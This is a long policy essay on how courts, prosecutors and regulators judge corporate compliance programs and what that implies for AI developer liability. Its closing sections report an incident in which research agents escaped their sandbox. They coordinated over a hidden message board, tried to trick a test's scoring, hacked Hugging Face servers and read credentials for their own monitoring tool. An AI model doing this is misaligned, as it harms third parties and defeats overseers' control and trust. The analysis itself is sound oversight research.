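Terry Yosie of the trade association replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security program included outside checks. His reply suggests that the industry had come to see the need for such checks. It doesn't contradict King and Lenox, whose data ended in 1996. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping to improve the program. King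 thinks successful programs need impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a credible threat from government or campaigners to make members comply.

In two later studies, published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 percent but cut the number of accidents by more than two-thirds. They compared members' plants with similar nonmember plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

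One possible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions. A company may take the same program seriously where failure would be costly and neglect it elsewhere. If so, a developer's good record on visible accidents would be weak evidence of how well it looks for misuse that nobody else can see.

### Training and complaints about harassment

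Since 1998, American employers have been able to defend against some harassment claims partly by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Most large employers now offer training and a formal way to complain. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev tested both in a 2019 study of 805 companies over 32 years.

The researchers had no reliable count of harassment, so they used the number of women in management as an indirect measure. Women often quit after being harassed, so an effective program should help a company keep its female managers and the women who might become managers.

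The share of women in management fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures. Earlier surveys had found that people who complained often faced retaliation and were seldom satisfied with the outcome. The share also fell after companies trained all employees on which behavior was forbidden, but it rose when they trained managers to spot trouble and step in.

The share of women in management depends on many things besides harassment, and companies might have adopted a procedure because conditions were getting worse. Still, Dobbin and Kalev followed the same companies before and after each change, which is better than comparing companies with and without a program. Their results also show why a checklist can mislead a court. A judge using one would have given a company credit for its grievance procedure and training course, even though both may have done harm.

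### When self-policing worked

Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses in the mid-2000s about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. Most had put only parts of a compliance system in place, often half-heartedly. Businesses that had faced enforcement action had done more.

Parker and Nielsen found that businesses with a formal system managed day-to-day compliance somewhat better. Managers' commitment, the resources they provided and how well they ran the business overall also mattered. The businesses reported on themselves, however, and may have overstated their efforts. The survey therefore gives modest support to the view that formal programs help, and stronger support to the view that similar programs can have very different effects.

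Jodi Short and Michael Toffel had better data from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under the agency's audit policy, introduced in 1995, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid most of the punitive part of the fine, though it may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the law. This is close to the credit that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for monitoring and reporting.

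In a 2010 study covering 1993 to 2003, Short and Toffel examined whether industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

Close supervision therefore helped, but promises made under threat were less reliable. A company that volunteers to look for problems may already care about fixing them, while one that has just been caught may promise changes only to satisfy the regulator. For the same reason, courts might be cautious about improvements that an AI developer announces after an accident.

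In 2011 Short and Toffel reported that plants that disclosed their own violations generally went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile begun inspecting these plants less, which seems to have been reasonable. These are the most encouraging results for a liability credit, but companies chose whether to disclose, and government inspectors could visit whether or not they did.

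### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside auditing comes from a randomized experiment, which largely avoids the problem that companies choose their own programs. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They studied 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

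Gujarat had required yearly pollution audits since 1996, and the rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor for inaccurate reports.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although the measurements at a typical textile factory should have cost around $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

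The researchers left about half the plants under the old system and made four changes for the others:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
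4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

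| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than engineers found a reading within the limit, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had apparently made up readings low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

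The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules. Their honesty depended on who had hired them, who paid them and whether anyone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

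About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Duflo and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

The fall in pollution was mainly in water, with no clear change in the air. Almost all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The likely reason is that the regulator usually issued a closure warning or cut off the electricity when a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely did either when a plant was slightly over. Honest audits changed behavior where the violations they reported carried serious penalties. By the same reasoning, a truthful audit of a large AI developer might achieve little if the worst penalty were a fine of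 $1 million.

The researchers had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy started to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped, but the comparison wasn't randomized. Around 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit report each year. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they checked if it had run longer.

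More complicated audits would require some changes to the design. If an auditor needs months to understand a client, as a financial auditor does, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments may need to last more than a year. They also discuss whether auditors in a market with only a few firms would be honest to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation might help, but the American experience with credit rating agencies and corporate auditors suggests it isn't enough.

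The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat in which the regulator inspected some plants about twice as often. They reported in 2018 that this reduced pollution only slightly. The regulator already had a fair idea of which plants were the worst, so many of the extra visits went to plants it was unlikely to punish. In 2015 Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors.

### Testing whether hotlines work

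Outsiders can sometimes check a company's program by trying to use it. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent four inquiries to the hotline of each of nearly 250 companies, about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes asked what to do in each case, so a working hotline would have to reply rather than just record the message.

At one company in five, an obstacle hindered use of the hotline, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. All these companies could have shown a prosecutor a document describing their hotline. Thirteen percent of the sample, possibly including some of the same companies, openly discouraged people from staying anonymous. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this.

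But more than 90 percent of companies replied in good time, and they responded as readily about harassment and discrimination as about financial matters. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore reports. The study appeared in a journal in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*.

A company can reply promptly to a hotline report and still not investigate it. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, where seven hotline calls over two years could have exposed a theft scheme early. Nobody followed up on the calls properly, and the company lost more than $100,000 instead of perhaps $7,000. Employees at the bank Wells Fargo reported fake customer accounts through the hotline, and senior managers did nothing.

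In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies whose use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1 percent less in settlements. The differences were larger over three years. This suggests that a high number of reports does not necessarily indicate a lot of misconduct.

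This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because employees who trust their managers may both use the hotline more and sue less. But the study does show that a judge shouldn't hold a large number of internal reports against a company without knowing what its managers did with them.

### What separates working programs from paper ones

Some of the strongest evidence is for outside inspection. California's workplace safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been inspected but weren't. In 2012 they reported that inspected workplaces had about 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, and they found no sign of lost jobs. Their 2023 study of randomly chosen federal inspections found that each inspection prevented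 an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, also a fall of about 9 percent.

Inspectors visited these workplaces in person and could impose fines, so reviewing documents alone might have had a smaller effect. The result also concerns common injuries, which researchers can count. They could not run the same test on disasters that happen once in decades.

Who pays the auditor matters outside Gujarat too. In a 2016 study, Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when they had visited the factory before, and when they had less training. These weren't randomized comparisons, but together with the Gujarat experiment they make a strong case against letting a company choose and pay the people who verify its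 program. California's new law on independent verification organizations would allow AI developers to choose and pay their verifiers.

Even when outsiders press a company to run a safety program, the results may depend on how well the company is managed. Laura Boudreau ran a randomized experiment, published in 2024, with 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. Foreign clothing companies pressed some of the factories to follow a local law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied better with the law and became slightly safer. The gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones didn't become safer, and their workers grew less satisfied with their jobs.

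The evidence about consequences for managers is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. In 2006 Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared methods of increasing diversity at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Giving particular staff or a committee responsibility for results worked best, while training aimed at reducing managers' bias did little. *Organizational justice and ethics program follow-through* (2001) surveyed employees and found that those who thought their company followed through on its ethics program reported less unethical behavior and were more willing to raise problems.

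Neither study tested what happens when a manager loses a bonus or a job. Punishing managers this way for accidents would probably help if the company also rewarded them for finding problems. If a manager's bonus depended only on having few reported incidents, the easiest way to earn it would be to discourage reports.

Publicity can also impose consequences. In 2020 Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the federal workplace safety agency that named companies with serious violations. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

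Similarly, a 2010 American law made mining companies include their safety violations in their financial reports. The information was already public, but Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the affected mines. Both measures publicized what had gone wrong at a company. Illinois SB 3444 would mainly have had developers publish what they planned to do, which puts less pressure on them.

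Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the Justice Department, and Soltes pointed out in 2018 that companies often measure training by counting how many employees complete it. A 98 percent completion rate looks good in court but doesn't show whether anyone learned anything or behaved differently. A company could instead test employees some months later, or compare misconduct in offices that had the course with misconduct in offices still waiting for it.

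*Measuring Compliance*, a 2022 book edited by Melissa Rorie and Benjamin van Rooij, explains that each measure misses something. Official records leave out undetected violations, and people don't always answer surveys honestly. A company that wants to know whether its program works therefore needs several measures, at least one of which its own staff can't influence. In Gujarat, that measure was a second reading, taken by an engineer who arrived unannounced.

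## How courts and regulators have judged compliance programs

Judges, juries and prosecutors seldom have a second reading like that. They usually decide years after the event, from documents and testimony that come mostly from the company. A liability credit depends on whether they can still tell a program that works from one that exists only on paper.

### Thirteen reductions in 34 years

Since 1991, the federal sentencing rules have offered convicted companies a 3-point reduction for an effective compliance program. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations in fiscal years 1992–2021 and that 11 of them got the reduction. Among organizations whose records showed whether they had a compliance program, 89.6 percent had none.

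The numbers have barely changed since. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Organizational Offenders* covers fiscal year 2022, and the Commission's tables for fiscal years 2023 through 2025 bring the total to 13.

| Fiscal years | Organizations sentenced | Judge applied the fine rules | Reduction for an effective program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2021 | 4,946 | 2,421 | 11 |
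| 2022 | 99 | 35 | 0 |
| 2023 | 113 | 45 | 1 |
| 2024 | 80 | 31 | 0 |
| 2025 | 110 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 5,348 | 2,568 | 13 |

Among the 2,568 cases where the fine rules applied, only about 1 company in 200 got the reduction. Comparing 13 with 5,348 makes the reduction look even rarer than it is, because the larger number includes cases where the rules didn't apply and a judge couldn't grant it. Those cases include environmental crimes and many companies too poor to pay.

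One possible reason so few companies get a fine reduction for their compliance programs is that the test is strict. Any program a judge considers at sentencing has already failed to prevent at least one crime. In 58.3 percent of the cases under the fine rules, managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it, which normally disqualifies a company from the reduction. If strictness is the main reason, judges rarely mistake a program that exists only on paper for a real one, but the reduction is also too unlikely to persuade companies to spend money on a real program.

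The other explanation is that companies with good programs seldom reach sentencing, because prosecutors settle with them or never charge them. In that case, statistics on convicted companies are little evidence of how well programs work in general.

There is decent evidence for this second explanation. About 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and companies that small often have neither a compliance program nor expensive lawyers. Public Citizen's *Corporate Prosecution Doldrums* charts a fall in corporate prosecutions from 304 in 2000 to 99 in 2022, alongside the leniency agreements that prosecutors offer instead. The Justice Department's March 2026 policy on self-reporting will probably keep more companies out of court. According to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*, the optometry company Campus Eye Management in July became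 the first healthcare company to avoid charges through the policy, so no judge will rule on its compliance program.

Selection doesn't fully explain why reductions are rare, though. In fiscal year 2021, 58 percent of sentenced organizations reported having a program, up from less than 20 percent in every year before 2018. If the lack of a program had been the only obstacle, reductions should have become more common, but judges granted only two in the next four years.

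The 11 earlier reductions also cast doubt on the test. Seven of those companies had points added because managers took part in the crime or tolerated it, and none had reported the crime to the authorities. Grilli and colleagues couldn't explain how the 11 programs met the requirements, because the reports judges receive before sentencing don't fully describe the programs. A judge assessing an AI developer's program under similar rules would find almost no precedents to learn from.

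### What prosecutors ask

Most of the judging therefore happens in prosecutors' offices. Since 2017 they have had written guidance, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) in its September 2024 edition. It contains three main questions:

1. Is the program well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
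3. Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors ask these questions about the program as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges. A company can therefore earn some credit for fixing its program after getting caught. Prosecutors may also give credit to a well-targeted program that failed to prevent the violation. They have no formula, and their guidance includes a warning about the "paper program."

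A company could answer the general question about design with a binder of policies. Many of the guidance's more detailed questions are about particular events, so their answers are harder to fake. Prosecutors ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because its compliance staff objected, whether managers have turned down those staff's requests for money and why, and whether anyone tests the hotline by following a report from start to finish. They also compare the technology the company gives its compliance staff with what it uses to find new business.

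These questions would work well for AI developers with small changes. A prosecutor could ask whether the safety team had ever delayed a release, which of the team's requests for computing power the company had denied in favor of training the next model, and whether the team's staff could read the monitoring logs without asking permission.

The 2024 edition added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask whether a company has assessed how AI might affect its ability to obey criminal law, whether it has controls to keep its AI reliable and limited to its intended purposes, what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with, and who is accountable. These questions seem best suited to a company that uses AI, such as a bank that screens payments with it. They don't cover how to judge a developer's tests for dangerous abilities.

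On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. The department prepared it with a task force it had created a month earlier. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

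*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo under which companies should be ready to explain what their AI has permission to do, how they track its risks, and how managers learn about incidents and respond. Telling a system to "follow the law" isn't enough to show that a compliance program is effective, but catching a problem early enough to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that the program was working. This rule is sensible because it gives a developer credit for something its program did.

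The memo has two large gaps. First, it doesn't require any particular tests or records, so the evidence prosecutors want may not exist. Second, unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't create criminal liability by itself, so prosecutors will look for people who took part willingly or deliberately avoided finding out. After an incident like the Hugging Face hack, they might close the case without examining the developer's program.

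### Morgan Stanley and Skansen

Prosecutors rarely explain in public why a compliance program persuaded them. They did so in April 2012, when Garth Peterson, a managing director in Morgan Stanley's Chinese property business, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's accounting controls. Peterson had persuaded the bank to sell part of a Shanghai building to what it believed was a state-owned company. The buyer was actually a shell company that Peterson owned with a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer, and it paid below market price.

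The Justice Department decided not to charge Morgan Stanley. Between 2002 and 2008 the bank held anti-corruption training for groups of its staff in Asia 54 times. It had trained its employee Peterson seven times and reminded him at least 35 times to obey the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Its compliance staff regularly monitored transactions, audited employees at random and tested for illegal payments. The bank also voluntarily reported the matter and cooperated.

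The training figures are the least convincing evidence, because forty-two lessons and reminders didn't stop Peterson and any company can produce such figures. The random audits are better evidence, and so is the fact that Peterson had to deceive the bank to carry out the scheme. The case was also fairly easy because the bank was one of Peterson's victims, and an AI developer whose model hurts strangers will seldom be able to say it was a victim too.

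A British jury reached the opposite result in *R v Skansen Interiors Ltd* (2018). Skansen was a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees in one open-plan office. Its managing director paid £10,000 in bribes to a client's project manager to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments in 2014, stopped another of £29,000, dismissed the managing director, introduced an anti-bribery policy and told the police.

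Prosecutors charged the company anyway with failing to prevent bribery, and Skansen argued that its earlier procedures had been "adequate." It had general policies on honest dealing, contracts that prohibited bribery, and a system for approving payments. It argued that such a small company didn't need anything more elaborate and that everyone knew bribery was wrong. The jury convicted Skansen, but by then the company was dormant and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment.

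English jurors don't give reasons, so no one knows which weakness mattered most. But Skansen could show little that it had done specifically about bribery before the crime. It had no compliance officer and no record of training staff on the Bribery Act, while Morgan Stanley had years of such records. People may have looked for evidence that a program operated, but the outcomes could also differ because large companies keep better files. The same problem would arise with AI if a startup took sensible precautions but wrote little down.

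The case also illustrates a drawback of all-or-nothing defenses. Skansen's new chief executive did nearly everything a prosecutor could want, but the company's honesty contributed to its conviction in Britain. American prosecutors might well have declined to charge it.

### Harassment policies in court

American employment law has a similar defense, and judges have been much easier to satisfy. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both from 1998, the Supreme Court decided when an employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor. If the harassment leads to something like a firing or demotion, the employer is liable whatever policies it had. Otherwise it can escape liability by proving two things:

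1. It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid harm in some other way.

This credit is very strong because an employer that proves both owes the employee no compensation. The Supreme Court didn't intend policies that exist only on paper to qualify. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard for a city that had a written harassment policy but never gave it to the beach staff. The Court ruled that the city couldn't have taken reasonable care.

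Lower courts had already been moving in the other direction. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and four colleagues coded more than a thousand federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they recorded whether the judge merely mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure, treated it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or deferred to it, meaning the judge accepted that the structure showed compliance without looking at whether it worked.

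Deference became more common over the period in both trial and appeals courts. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power or support, and when they had to infer something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

The study is limited because most cases settle without an opinion, and a judge who deferred to a policy may still have reached the right result. Its sample also ends a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it can't show how the defense has worked. But there is reason to think the defense made the problem worse. In 2016 a task force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, reported that about three-quarters of people who experienced harassment never told a manager or union representative. If employees are afraid to use a complaint procedure, their silence can help the employer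 prove the second part of the defense. Dobbin and Kalev's finding that grievance procedures may have driven women out of management adds to this concern.

Judges assessing an AI developer's program would face similar temptations. They can easily confirm that the developer has a safety committee, a published framework and a list of tests. Finding out whether the committee could have stopped a launch takes much more work, and an injured person with one lawyer may not be able to help them do it.

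### When directors fail to oversee

Delaware courts also judge oversight, because state law allows shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Any money recovered goes to the company, so these suits don't compensate the people it injured.

Directors' duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about legal and other serious risks, and must respond to its warnings. To hold directors liable, shareholders have to show that the directors never tried to set up a system, or had one and consciously ignored it; simple carelessness isn't enough. For more than 20 years, judges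 dismissed nearly all such claims early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. A lower court thought this was enough to dismiss the case. Delaware's supreme court disagreed because neither the manuals nor the inspections showed that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. No board committee dealt with food safety, managers had no duty to report on it to the board, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Tests had found listeria in the plants for years, but the directors had not heard about it. The case settled for $60 million.

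In 2021, a judge also let a claim by Boeing's shareholders against the company's directors continue. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject, and employees' safety complaints had no reliable way to reach the directors. The board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the claim.

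Both courts did not settle for documents that would have satisfied many employment judges. But neither held a trial, and the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The boards had also done so little that the cases were relatively simple. A board that has learned from *Marchand* can create a safety committee, schedule four meetings a year and keep good minutes.

In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a *Caremark* claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered one of the worst cyberattacks in American history. The directors had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity, but the full board never discussed the subject in the 26 months before the attack came to light. The judge considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, which a *Caremark* claim requires, partly because the committees existed. The ruling is defensible, since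 directors aren't meant to be liable under *Caremark* for mediocre oversight. But this makes winning a *Caremark* case weak evidence of a good oversight program, and an AI developer's board shouldn't get a credit for it.

### When a published promise becomes the claim

The SolarWinds attack also led to a case about how the company had publicly described its security program. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023.

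Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company told customers that it followed NIST's cybersecurity framework, required strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems. The SEC relied on internal messages and presentations in which staff had described serious weaknesses. It alleged that too many employees had broad administrative access and that one password was "solarwinds123."

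In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims against SolarWinds. He ruled that those about how the company disclosed the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation." He also dismissed those based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts, because their boasts about security were too vague for an investor to rely on. But he allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue, because its descriptions of passwords and access controls were specific enough that they could be shown to be false.

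No court decided whether they were. The SEC and the defendants told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, and that November the SEC dropped the case without any payment. The agency said its decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases. Shareholders who had brought a similar suit received $26 million in a 2022 settlement.

Safety frameworks and model cards are documents of the same kind, and California's suit against OpenAI also alleges deceptive promises about safety. The 2024 ruling is encouraging for people who want companies held to their published plans, because it allowed a regulator to compare a company's public description with its private records. But it also gives lawyers a reason to write vaguer descriptions, since a developer that promises to "take biological risks seriously" faces less legal risk than one that promises to run three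 named tests before every release. A law that gives developers credit for publishing their plans would have to require specific promises, which Illinois SB 3444, with its "high-level summary," did not do.

### Why some judged better than others

Nobody has checked these decisions against an independent measure of whether the programs worked, so any ranking of how well courts and regulators judged them is partly guesswork. Prosecutors ask the best questions about compliance programs. The judges in *Marchand* and the Boeing case noticed when a company's system did not reach its board. The employment judges in Edelman's study have the weakest record, even though they had the most practice at judging such programs.

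Expertise explains some of the difference. The Justice Department wrote its guidance under its first corporate compliance specialist, and by 2022 it had a unit that included former compliance officers, according to Grilli and colleagues. But expertise didn't prevent a serious mistake about Boeing. In January 2021 prosecutors agreed to defer fraud charges over the 737 MAX. They didn't insist on an independent monitor, partly because Boeing had improved its compliance program. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate program. Prosecutors had relied largely on Boeing's own reports, much as Gujarat's regulator relied on auditors paid by the factories.

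Access to internal records probably matters more. Before they sued, Boeing's shareholders used a Delaware law to obtain more than 600,000 pages of company documents, so they could point to what was missing from years of board minutes. By contrast, an employee suing over harassment usually knows how the company handled only one complaint and needs a judge's help to learn about the others. Delaware narrowed its law in 2025, and shareholders can now usually get only formal materials such as minutes and board presentations, which are the easiest documents for a company to polish.

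Placing the burden of proof on the defendant does not ensure that a court will test its compliance program strictly. Skansen had to prove that its procedures were adequate, and failed. Employers also have to prove their defense, yet many have persuaded judges with little more than a policy and a phone number for complaints. Making an AI developer prove that its program worked would help only if the court also decided in advance what counts as proof, because otherwise the developer will offer whatever evidence is easiest to produce.

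Hindsight, by contrast, biases people toward blaming companies that were careful. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a possible flood, and 24 percent said it should. A second group had the same information but also learned that the flood had happened, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent for not having paid. Telling people to ignore the outcome made little difference. A 2001 study of 167 federal magistrate judges found that learning a case's outcome also changed how predictable they thought it had been.

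A developer might therefore face a jury that is too harsh because it knows an accident happened, or a judge who is too lenient because the paperwork looks complete. The best protection against both mistakes is evidence from before the accident, such as the warnings staff raised, the tests they ran and what managers decided when a result was bad. In the Boeing case, some of the most damaging evidence was the board's agendas from before the first crash, which did not list safety as a regular item.

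## Whether AI safety programs can be judged today

OpenAI has already publicly described the warnings its staff received before the attack on Hugging Face and what they did about them. In July 2026 the company had most of what a judge might look for in an oversight program: a safety framework, tests for dangerous abilities, isolated testing environments, monitoring tools and security staff on call. The attack is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can tell how well such a program works.

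### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it didn't plan to release. It had set up many of the agents running on them to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and turned an internal software service into a message board, where they shared what they had found.

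OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop this before the attack:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
2. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
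3. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The people leading the response hadn't known about the board.

By July 8 the agents had rebuilt it. They were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards it uses in public products to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

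Two nonprofits, the model evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, investigated what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common goal was to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could trick it.

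The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behavior. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment for weaknesses when the proper tools didn't work, and sometimes earned rewards for succeeding that way.

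Parts of the oversight program worked. Staff noticed the problem in May and a tool detected it in June, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put the reports together. Similarly, employees' safety complaints at Boeing didn't reach its directors.

OpenAI later ran an automated review system on some of the agents' work and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These results show that OpenAI could build useful safeguards but hadn't fully applied them to its most dangerous tests. A court would need to know which of these safeguards were ready in July, since it's easier to catch an attack after studying it.

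### What California alleges

All the evidence so far comes from OpenAI or from investigators it invited. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes broader claims, but no court has ruled on them yet.

| | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | OpenAI relaxed them to measure what the models could do | OpenAI deliberately removed them from models it knew were dangerous |
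| Early warnings | With hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed them |
| Discovery | A monitoring alert on July 19 led staff to link the agents to Hugging Face the next day | OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack |
| Cause | Training rewarded some cheating, and agents rarely gave up on hopeless tasks | OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety |

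Internal messages could probably settle the disagreement about how failures were discovered. The answer matters because a program that detects its own failures deserves more credit than one that depends on victims to report them.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. If California proves this, it will have strong evidence of paper compliance. One broken rule at a company that usually followed its policies would be much weaker evidence.

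*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes at least 80 incidents as undisclosed, but by Xinhua's figures the number is a little over 50. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

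OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require a report, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The EU AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents. That duty starts when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the model that did most of the hacking was never put on the market.

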